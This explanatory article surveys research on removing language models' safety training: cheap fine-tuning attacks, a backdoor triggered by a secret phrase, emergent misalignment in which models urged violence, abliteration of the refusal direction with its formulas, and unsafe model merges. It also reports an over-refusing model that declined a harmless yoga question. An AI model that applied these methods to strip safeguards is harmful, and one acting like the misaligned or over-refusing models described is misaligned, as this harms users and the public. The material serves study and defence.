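A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and fine-tuning makes the tokens in the new examples more probable. For each example, the training program calculates a loss, −log p(answer | request), which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. A token with a 1% chance adds about 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.7 for a token with a 50% chance, so training concentrates on the tokens in the examples that the model was least likely to write.

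Further training can make a model that was trained to refuse more likely to begin a harmful answer. The probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 100%, so as a compliant opening becomes more likely, a refusal becomes less likely. The same weights produce the reply to every request, which is why the change can spread to requests that were not among the training examples.

The adapters introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) greatly reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. An adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix W. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is a small number called the rank. The adapter therefore has r(d + k) trainable numbers, compared with the dk numbers in W.

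GPT-3, for example, has square matrices 12,288 numbers wide, each holding about 151 million numbers. A rank-4 adapter for one of them needs 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 numbers, 1,536 times fewer. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and training begins from exactly the original model.

Hu and colleagues saved even more across the whole of GPT-3 because they adapted only some of its matrices. The file they had to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Someone can therefore share an altered model by sharing just the small file, which others add to their own copy of the original.

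### Ten examples for twenty cents

Two studies in 2023 showed how little it took to undo safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on their own hardware. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use the developers prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got a 5, the most harmful score.

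| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 that taught obedience, with no harmful content | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 72.1% |
| A large, harmless set of instructions and answers | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |

The starting rates differ because each test used its own system prompt, and the obedience row gives the highest of several results. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not stop any of these runs. A stricter filter would not have solved the problem, because the obedience examples contained nothing offensive, and GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged none of them.

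The result in the last row is the most awkward for ordinary users because it can happen without bad intent. The damage was smaller, but training on a second harmless data set had a similar effect. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training them to be more helpful had conflicted with it.

They also showed that testing a fine-tuned model may not reveal the change. They trained one version of GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a secret phrase. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the phrase and 63.3% of the same requests with it.

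The other study looked at a much larger model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained adapters for Llama 2 Chat on a single graphics processor for under $200, including the cost of generating training examples. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered one refused five. The altered model also answered most of a set of further questions about copyright, a subject its new training had not covered.

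Fine-tuning did not reduce the model's general ability. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on a test of common-sense reasoning. Lermen and colleagues also tried a simple jailbreak on the original models, which still refused between 35% and 55% of requests, so fine-tuning was far more effective at preventing refusals than that particular jailbreak. The study counted refusals but did not check whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone do harm.

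Safety training was no harder to remove from newer models, and removing it became cheaper. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), standard fine-tuning removed it from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The resulting adapter was smaller than 100 megabytes. By then, researchers had also removed GPT-4's protections through fine-tuning. OpenAI has since fine-tuned one of its own open-weight models before release to estimate the worst case.

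### Why so little training is enough

One explanation is that safety training mainly affects how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which compared chat models with the pretrained models they were built from.

Refusals tend to start the same way. The small Llama 2 Chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful test requests. Supplying the first few words of a refusal to pretrained models with no safety training cut Llama's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Google's Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned from ordinary text how such a reply continues. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

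The researchers fed harmful answers, one token at a time, to a pretrained model and its chat version. At each position they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differed. The divergence was largest over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

The paper's explanation for this is plausible. People who write example answers for safety training do not normally start giving harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in how to recover from one.

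Anything that gets a model past its first few words should therefore defeat its refusals, which is consistent with the jailbreaks that ask for a cheerful opening phrase. When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

Fine-tuning does the same thing permanently. The researchers trained Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples and tested it after every second update to its weights. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Training changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens of its replies. This may also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safeguards, since the reply in nearly every harmless example starts by being helpful.

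Later work supports the explanation but also shows that safety training does not have to be shallow. In the 2024 study, a model trained on replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals became more resistant to several jailbreaks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of training with standard direct preference optimisation on three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded. Neither result shows that such a model would stay safe if someone were determined to retrain it.

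*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also qualifies the explanation. The paper interrupts harmful replies by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then examines the model's internal activity at that point. The signs that the content was harmful became clearer the later the marker appeared in the reply. So a model can carry information that its answer is harmful and still keep writing it. "Shallow" therefore describes how safety training affects what the model writes, but perhaps not everything the model has learned about harm.

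### Losing safeguards by accident

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to handle a language or a task better. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) measured how this affects the amount of abuse a model produces. They gave 28 small models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke toxic text. They used an automatic classifier to count the replies that abused people for characteristics such as religion or sex.

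The developers' own training had cut the share of toxic outputs from 6.6% to 0.6% for one Gemma model and from 7.8% to 4.1% for Llama 3.1. After Hawkins and colleagues trained small adapters on harmless instructions, the share rose again to 6.0% for the Gemma model and 7.3% for Llama 3.1. Of the six models, only Llama 2 showed no credible change.

After fine-tuning, an older Gemma model's score rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, higher than the 5.0% its pretrained version had scored. If fine-tuning had only made the model forget its safety training, we would expect the score to return to about 5%. Either the new data also changed the model's behaviour in some other way, or the test was too noisy to tell.

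The researchers also tested popular variants that other people had published on Hugging Face, two for each of the six chat models. The results were hard to guess from the descriptions:

| Variant | Toxic replies from the original | Toxic replies from the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, "uncensored" | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 2, abliterated | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, for customer support | 1.1% | 2.4% |
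| Llama 3.1, for German | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1, for Chinese | 4.1% | 5.5% |

Overall, neither the German nor the Chinese variant differed credibly from the original in toxicity. On the prompts most likely to provoke abuse, however, the German variant produced less toxic text than the original and the Chinese variant produced more. Removing a model's refusals does not in itself make it abusive, which makes the abliterated model's low score less surprising.

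None of the community variants came with published safety results, even though people had downloaded the models in the study's final selection more than 60,000 times in the previous month. Two variants per model is a small sample, and the classifier was applied to only the first 50 tokens of each reply. The study cannot establish how common accidental damage is, but its results are a good reason not to assume that a variant has kept the original's safeguards.

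### When training reverses behaviour

The models described so far had mostly lost a safeguard. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported something closer to a reversal, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with code that contained a security weakness. None of the examples was about harming people, yet the resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and called for the eradication of humanity.

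How often this happened depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. People usually cite the 20% figure. The rate with the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

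Training on secure code, as a control, did not have this effect. In a second control, the training examples showed a user asking for insecure code for a security course and the assistant supplying the same kind of code as before, and the malicious answers largely disappeared. This suggested that the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than the code itself.

Emergent misalignment appears mainly in answers to harmless questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found no strong signal when they gave their model a standard set of harmful requests. Measuring only how often a model complies with harmful requests could therefore miss the change.

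#### What causes it

Researchers at OpenAI soon found the same effect outside programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice.

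The team also repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. It became misaligned about as easily, so the effect does not depend on breaking refusal training. This is also partial evidence against the Waluigi hypothesis, that training a model to behave well makes the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. The evidence is only partial because this version had still been trained to be a helpful assistant. In reinforcement learning, the versions without safety training became more misaligned than those with it.

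Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after the bad training. A feature they called the "toxic persona" had become more active. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the altered models made them behave better. Some reasoning models trained on bad advice mentioned a "bad boy persona" or DAN in their written reasoning.

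On this view, the model can already imitate many kinds of people. Careless or malicious answers are evidence about the kind of person writing them, and the simplest way for further training to make such answers more likely is to strengthen that character in general. The model then shows the same character in replies on unrelated subjects.

Experiments in 2026 gave this account some support. Nadaf had an unmodified Qwen model process identical replies under two sets of instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in the model's internal activity overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this shared pattern during fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the unmodified model raised them to as much as 45.4%. But the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, which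 alone may explain why the misaligned answers disappeared.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Training a model directly on those pages did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did, so the form of the training data matters as well as its subject.

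Other papers explain the effect differently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, rather than simply replacing one clear personality with another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats the effect as ordinary generalisation, in which a model behaves worst on prompts that it represents similarly to its training data. In three of the four data sets tested, however, this similarity was correlated with how open-ended the prompt was, so their effects are hard to separate.

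#### How solid the finding is

The basic effect has held up across many models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. But when Nadaf repeated the security-course control on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, he found the reverse of the original result. The control produced 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the ordinary insecure code. These rates are low and come from one model, but they weaken the claim that intent makes the difference.

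It is also unclear how easily the change can be undone. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 good examples to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Rao's team at first saw the model recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice and then resist attempts to misalign it again. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once the team matched the lengths, it could misalign the model again.

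Many studies also combine different kinds of behaviour into one score. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to people, in eight open-weight models, each trained on 13 data sets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could behave badly in different ways. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no change. This is better evidence than a single score on a handful of questions, although the researchers trained each model only once on each data set.

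For people who share variants, the practical risk is probably smaller than the laboratory results suggest. Most of those results come from fine-tuning on thousands of artificial examples that are consistently bad. When the OpenAI team used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Someone fine-tuning on ordinary data is more likely to get the patchy loss of safeguards that Hawkins and colleagues found.

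### Training away political censorship

Some refusals protect a government more than the public. R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often declines to discuss subjects the Chinese government censors, or repeats the official position on them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer questions on these subjects. Perplexity said the new version answered them and still reasoned as well as the original.

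Independent tests mostly supported the claim about censorship. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. They wrote the beginning of the model's replies to get it to list subjects it would not discuss. At full precision, the model showed little sign of the old censorship, but a quantised copy again gave refusals that followed the Chinese Communist Party's line.

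Perplexity's training had apparently weakened the old behaviour without erasing it, and rounding the weights brought some of it back. Anyone who runs a quantised copy, in which the weights are rounded to save memory, could therefore get answers that tests of the full model would not have predicted.

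## How can a model's weights be edited without training it?

People can change a model's weights with arithmetic instead of fine-tuning, although some methods need a second, already trained model. The best-known edit, abliteration, came out of research into what happens inside a chat model when it refuses a request.

### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it holds a list of numbers called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. The list has 1,536 numbers in a small Qwen model and 5,120 in a larger one. Mathematically, the list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in the space is a particular mix of the numbers. Researchers have linked many concepts to such directions.

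Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal in each of the 13 open-weight chat models they tested, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted the second average from the first. Dividing the difference by its own length gives a vector r of length 1, the refusal direction. To remove it from an activation x, they calculated

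x′ = x − r(r·x)

The product r·x measures how far x extends along r. The formula subtracts that much and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged.

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (7, 1) on harmful requests and (4, −3) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with activations (10, 5) has a component along r of 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Removing that component leaves (10, 5) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3), which is the harmless average. Conversely, adding the difference (3, 4) to the harmless average gives (7, 1), the harmful average.

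Arditi and colleagues tested both operations on real models. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, checked the replies for stock refusal phrases, and used a separate classifier to judge whether the content was unsafe. The unaltered models refused nearly every request. With the direction removed, they refused far less often and produced unsafe content. Adding the difference made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

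Removing the direction suppressed refusal, and adding it produced refusal even when there was no reason to refuse. Together, these two tests are much stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

### From activations to weights

So far the change lasts only while someone intervenes in the running model. Abliteration makes it permanent by applying the same projection to the weights. If a weight matrix W adds its output to the activations, the edited matrix is

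W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

where rᵀ is r written as a row. Whatever W′ receives as input, its output has no component along r. Once every matrix of this kind has been edited, the model can no longer represent the refusal direction, and it behaves exactly as if someone were projecting its activations at every step.

The edit requires harmful requests, but no training and no harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. They argued that this did not substantially change the risk of releasing open weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals. Fine-tuning costs reported in the same year were just as low, which supports their argument.

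The edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of a standard set of 159 harmful requests, compared with 7% to 10% before the edit. The Llama 2 results depended heavily on the system prompt. The edited 7-billion-parameter model complied with 22.6% of requests when given Meta's default prompt, which includes explicit safety guidelines, and 79.9% without it. Instructions can therefore still make a model refuse some requests after its refusal direction is removed, but anyone running downloaded weights can leave out the system prompt.

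Some jailbreaks may work by temporarily suppressing the same refusal direction that abliteration permanently removes. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of characters that an automated search had found to defeat refusals in a small Qwen model. Adding the string to harmful requests strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while adding random strings of the same length did not. They tested only one string on one model.

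Safety training has changed since 2024, but *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that newer open-weight models are not uniformly harder to alter than their predecessors.

### One direction or several?

Refusal turned out to depend on more than a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation instead of averaging to search for directions that produced refusal when added, stopped it when removed, and otherwise left replies to harmless requests unchanged.

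They found whole cone-shaped regions of such directions. A cone contains every combination λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … of mutually perpendicular vectors b in which no λ is negative. In two dimensions, that is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. All the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested had refusal cones of up to five dimensions. The results weakened as they added dimensions, and removing a direction sampled from a cone more often had little effect. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones.

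A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that responds to many similar changes in the activations. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction often affected another, even when the two were at right angles, because later layers mix the activations again. They then added a stricter condition, that removing either direction must leave the other as strongly present as before, and found several directions that met it and still affected refusal. In a small Gemma model, removing more of these directions together prevented more refusals, and removing four or more worked better than removing the single averaged direction.

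All the directions were optimised towards the same target answers, so the search may have missed other mechanisms or made the ones it found look more alike than they are. It is also unclear how much the extra dimensions matter in practice. Young reviews two later papers that suggest they may matter little. One found distinct refusal directions that had nearly identical effects, and the other found that a single dimension was enough to steer refusals triggered by safety concerns. A model can represent refusal in several dimensions and still lose most of its refusal behaviour when someone removes one of them.

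### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues said they did not know what their direction represented. It might be refusal itself, or something like "harm" or "danger" that leads to refusal. If it represented harm, an abliterated model would treat a dangerous request as a harmless one.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence against that in three chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Harmful requests clustered together at the first point whether or not the model refused them, while at the second point requests clustered by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction extracted from the first point was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction extracted from the second.

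Their most convincing experiment separated harmfulness from refusal by reversing the usual answers. After a harmless request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", so the model now classed the request as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If the refusal direction had represented the judgement of harm, that answer should have changed too.

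The separation also helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began accepting harmful requests they had not seen in training, but their internal signal of harmfulness barely changed. Several kinds of jailbreak also suppressed refusal while the harmfulness signal often stayed high, but persuasive rewording sometimes lowered that signal too.

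An unaltered model can also register that a request is harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models on harmful requests in 18 languages. When the requests were simply translated, Llama 3.1's average compliance rate rose from about 8% in languages with the most training data, such as English and Spanish, to over 70% in those with less. For languages in the middle, such as Turkish and Hindi, a simple classifier could still tell harmful from harmless requests by reading the model's activations, even where the model often complied. The signal didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to set off a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier's accuracy fell close to chance in the later layers. A classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so this is weaker evidence than Zhao's experiment with the reversed answers.

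### Adding and subtracting what a model has learned

Abliteration removes a component that researchers find by looking at activations. Task arithmetic works on the weights directly and treats everything a model learned in fine-tuning as one quantity that people can add, scale or subtract. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

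where θ stands for all of a model's weights. The edited model is θ + λτ, with λ setting the strength. Adding τ to the original at λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. A negative λ pushes the behaviour the other way. If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.80, subtracting the change from the original gives 0.20.

Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic by editing its weights. They fine-tuned it on abusive comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The toxic share of output fell from 4.8% in the original model to 0.8%, and the edited model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning on inoffensive comments instead reduced the share only to 1.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect, so the improvement came from the direction of the change and not from disturbing the weights.

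The same operation can weaken safeguards, because safety training is also a learned change. In principle, someone with both the pretrained model and the chat model can calculate the difference between their weights and remove as much of it as they like from the chat model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with their pretrained versions in varying proportions. As the pretrained share grew, scores on a test of toxic output worsened towards the pretrained model's level, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat, between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

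The paper argues that such a mix adds no new risk, because the pretrained model is already public and the mix is at least as safe as that model. This does not follow from the scores, because a pretrained model follows instructions poorly. A mix that has lost its refusals but still follows instructions could be more useful to someone with bad intentions than either original model. However, the difference between the two models also contains the training that makes a chat model helpful, so mixing them to remove refusals also removes some of that training.

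### What merges inherit

Merging extends the same sum to several models:

θ(merged) = θ(original) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Setting both λs to one half gives the plain average of two fine-tunes of the same model. Before merging, other methods discard small changes, resolve conflicts where fine-tuning moved a weight in opposite directions in two models, or drop changes at random and enlarge the rest.

Ilharco and colleagues found that adding two task vectors produced an image classifier that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models. A classifier combining all eight of their tasks kept 91.2%. Addition works well because changes learned for different tasks tend to be nearly at right angles, so they interfere little. But *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that models are highly nonlinear and that combined changes can produce behaviour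 that addition would not predict.

Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging specialist models into a safety-trained one without precautions can weaken its safeguards. A larger comparison by Ma, Shi and colleagues, *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), suggests that the effect depends on which models are merged. They made 120 merges by combining three chat models with either a harmless maths specialist or an uncensored variant, using four methods at five strengths. They gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted a reply as compliance only if two automated judges agreed it was unsafe.

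| Original model | Compliance before merging | Merged with the maths model | Merged with the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 48% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |

Qwen and Llama became less safe as the uncensored model's share of the merge increased. The merging method made little difference. Mistral, which started with the weakest safeguards, became less safe whichever model was merged into it. The apparent safety gain from the maths model came mostly from an error in how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so it isn't evidence that merging in a maths model improves safety.

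Merges can also inherit a weakness that plain requests do not reveal. On plain requests, the Qwen and Llama maths merges looked about equally safe. When Ma and colleagues tried six public jailbreak templates on each request, at least one template worked on 66% to 76% of requests to the Qwen merges, but on only 22% to 24% of requests to the Llama merges. The Qwen merges probably inherited most of this weakness from the original Qwen model, whose own compliance doubled from 24% to 48% under a different automated attack.

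*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested ten pairwise merges of five specialist models and found that they complied with almost no plain harmful requests. This more reassuring result is compatible with the other findings because the source models were safety-trained and none had been uncensored. The paper's main concern is again inherited weakness, because an attack developed against a shared ancestor can work on many of the merges descended from it.

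Parent models that pass safety tests separately can still produce an unsafe merged model if someone has tampered with them. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack that alters models so that they refuse harmful requests before merging but not afterwards. Across nine language models and four merging methods, the merged models gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time. This was a laboratory demonstration, but it is a reason to test the merged model itself, ideally with jailbreaks as well as plain requests.

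### Why most abilities survive

Abliteration matters partly because the edited models remain useful. Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on their models before and after the edit, and the table gives the scores for the largest model in each family.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 to 51.8 | 32.0 to 31.3 | 47.1 to 44.7 |
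| Yi 34B | 74.9 to 73.5 | 65.0 to 65.5 | 55.4 to 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 to 63.1 | 53.0 to 54.5 | 52.8 to 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 to 79.8 | 91.2 to 90.8 | 61.8 to 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 to 76.5 | 75.5 to 76.3 | 56.4 to 55.0 |

Performance on knowledge and maths hardly changed. Ma and colleagues found the same in a newer Qwen model, where removing one refusal direction raised compliance from 20% to 64% but lowered the maths and knowledge scores by about a point each.

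TruthfulQA scores fell in every case, perhaps because the test covers subjects close to those models refuse to discuss, such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Some of the loss may come from crude editing. Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised directions reduced the loss by about 40% on average, so the averaged direction probably encodes more than refusal.

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so nearly all of it remains available after someone edits out the refusals. The tests in the table do not measure skill at dangerous tasks, and removing refusals does not give a model new abilities. In one study that Young cites, removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

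## How many altered models are there, and who makes them and why?

Hugging Face hosts several thousand language models that people have altered to weaken their safeguards, along with several thousand compressed copies of those models. Four counts from 2025 and 2026 range from about 6,000 to 12,000, mainly because they include different things.

### Why the counts differ

The simplest way to count altered models is to search for labels. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University searched Hugging Face for 18 terms that people use to advertise missing safeguards. He ended up with 8,608 repositories, pages that usually hold one model each. The terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", so he probably counted some models whose refusals nobody had changed. He would also have missed altered models with uninformative names and descriptions.

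Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find those as well. They built a network linking each model to the models and training data sets its maker had built it from. Using the models' descriptions, they labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained. They then trained a program to classify the rest from their descriptions and their relatives in the network. For example, a model trained on toxic text is probably uncensored even if its page doesn't mention it. In tests, the program classified 98.9% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. It found 11,598 uncensored models in all. Because the labels came from descriptions, which the program also used, the 98.9% partly measures how well it reads descriptions.

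An NPR report from May, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), gives a narrower figure of over 6,000 abliterated models listed on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which separates original altered models from compressed copies.

| Source | Data up to | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
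| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without safeguards, including copies | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories of text models that match the search terms, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original altered models and compressed copies, separately | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated | Over 6,000 |

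Copies account for much of the difference. Lin and colleagues' total includes 8,647 compressed models, about three quarters of the list. Without them, about 2,950 remain, fairly close to 10a Labs' 3,471 originals. The match is partly a coincidence, since 10a Labs' data extend eight months later and exclude everything from before 2024.

The definitions differ too. Lin and colleagues counted every model without safeguards, including those that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is a pretrained model that the French company Mistral released without moderation. The list also includes GPT-J, the basis of GPT-4chan. Nobody removed safeguards from either model, so the study's largest download figures mostly reflect the popularity of ordinary open-weight models.

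WYSU's figure covers abliteration only. It probably includes compressed copies, because a copy usually keeps the label of the model it came from. If so, a tenfold rise in the number listed doesn't mean people altered ten times as many models. Abliteration has clearly become popular, though. The same report cites a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those altered by other methods.

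All four counts cover Hugging Face and depend largely on what people write about their own models. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list had also spread to five other platforms.

Even the highest total is well under 1% of all the models on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the 8,608 repositories he studied, although Hugging Face gave no figure for about a tenth of them. By comparison, one ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million. Downloads overstate the number of users, because people often download a model again when they run it on a new machine.

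### Makers and repackagers

10a Labs examined repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything from 15 accounts it already knew were prolific. This gave 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as false matches. Besides the originals and copies, it identified 547 merges and 178 malicious data sets.

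At least 1,055 accounts had published original altered models, and at least 1,011 had published compressed copies. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published compressed copies. Of the accounts that published originals, 61% published just one, but 22 accounts made 31% of all the originals.

Repackaging is more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the copies:

- The busiest made 36% and takes requests from the public. Its request page has about 3,000 discussions.
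- The second made 11% and chose models by looking for words associated with uncensoring.
- The third made 4% and converts models of every kind. Altered models are only 6% of its output.

The owner of the third account claims to belong to the first account's team, so the three accounts may be two operations. 10a Labs saw no sign that repackagers coordinate with producers. Repackagers take whatever is public, and some make copies when users ask.

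Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, more than nine per model. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

A quantised copy is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It also sits under another account, so it stays there if Hugging Face removes the original. 10a Labs argues that, in practice, a model has to be quantised before it is available at scale to application developers.

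Sokhansanj's download figures don't fit that argument well. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, quantised models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the tracked downloads. Yet the same study found that one account, which 10a Labs later ranked as the busiest repackager, had 21.5% of all downloads. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the reason may be that Sokhansanj left a third of the repositories out of his analysis of quantisation because their labels were unclear. Repackaging clearly helps altered models survive, but nobody has established how much of their use depends on it.

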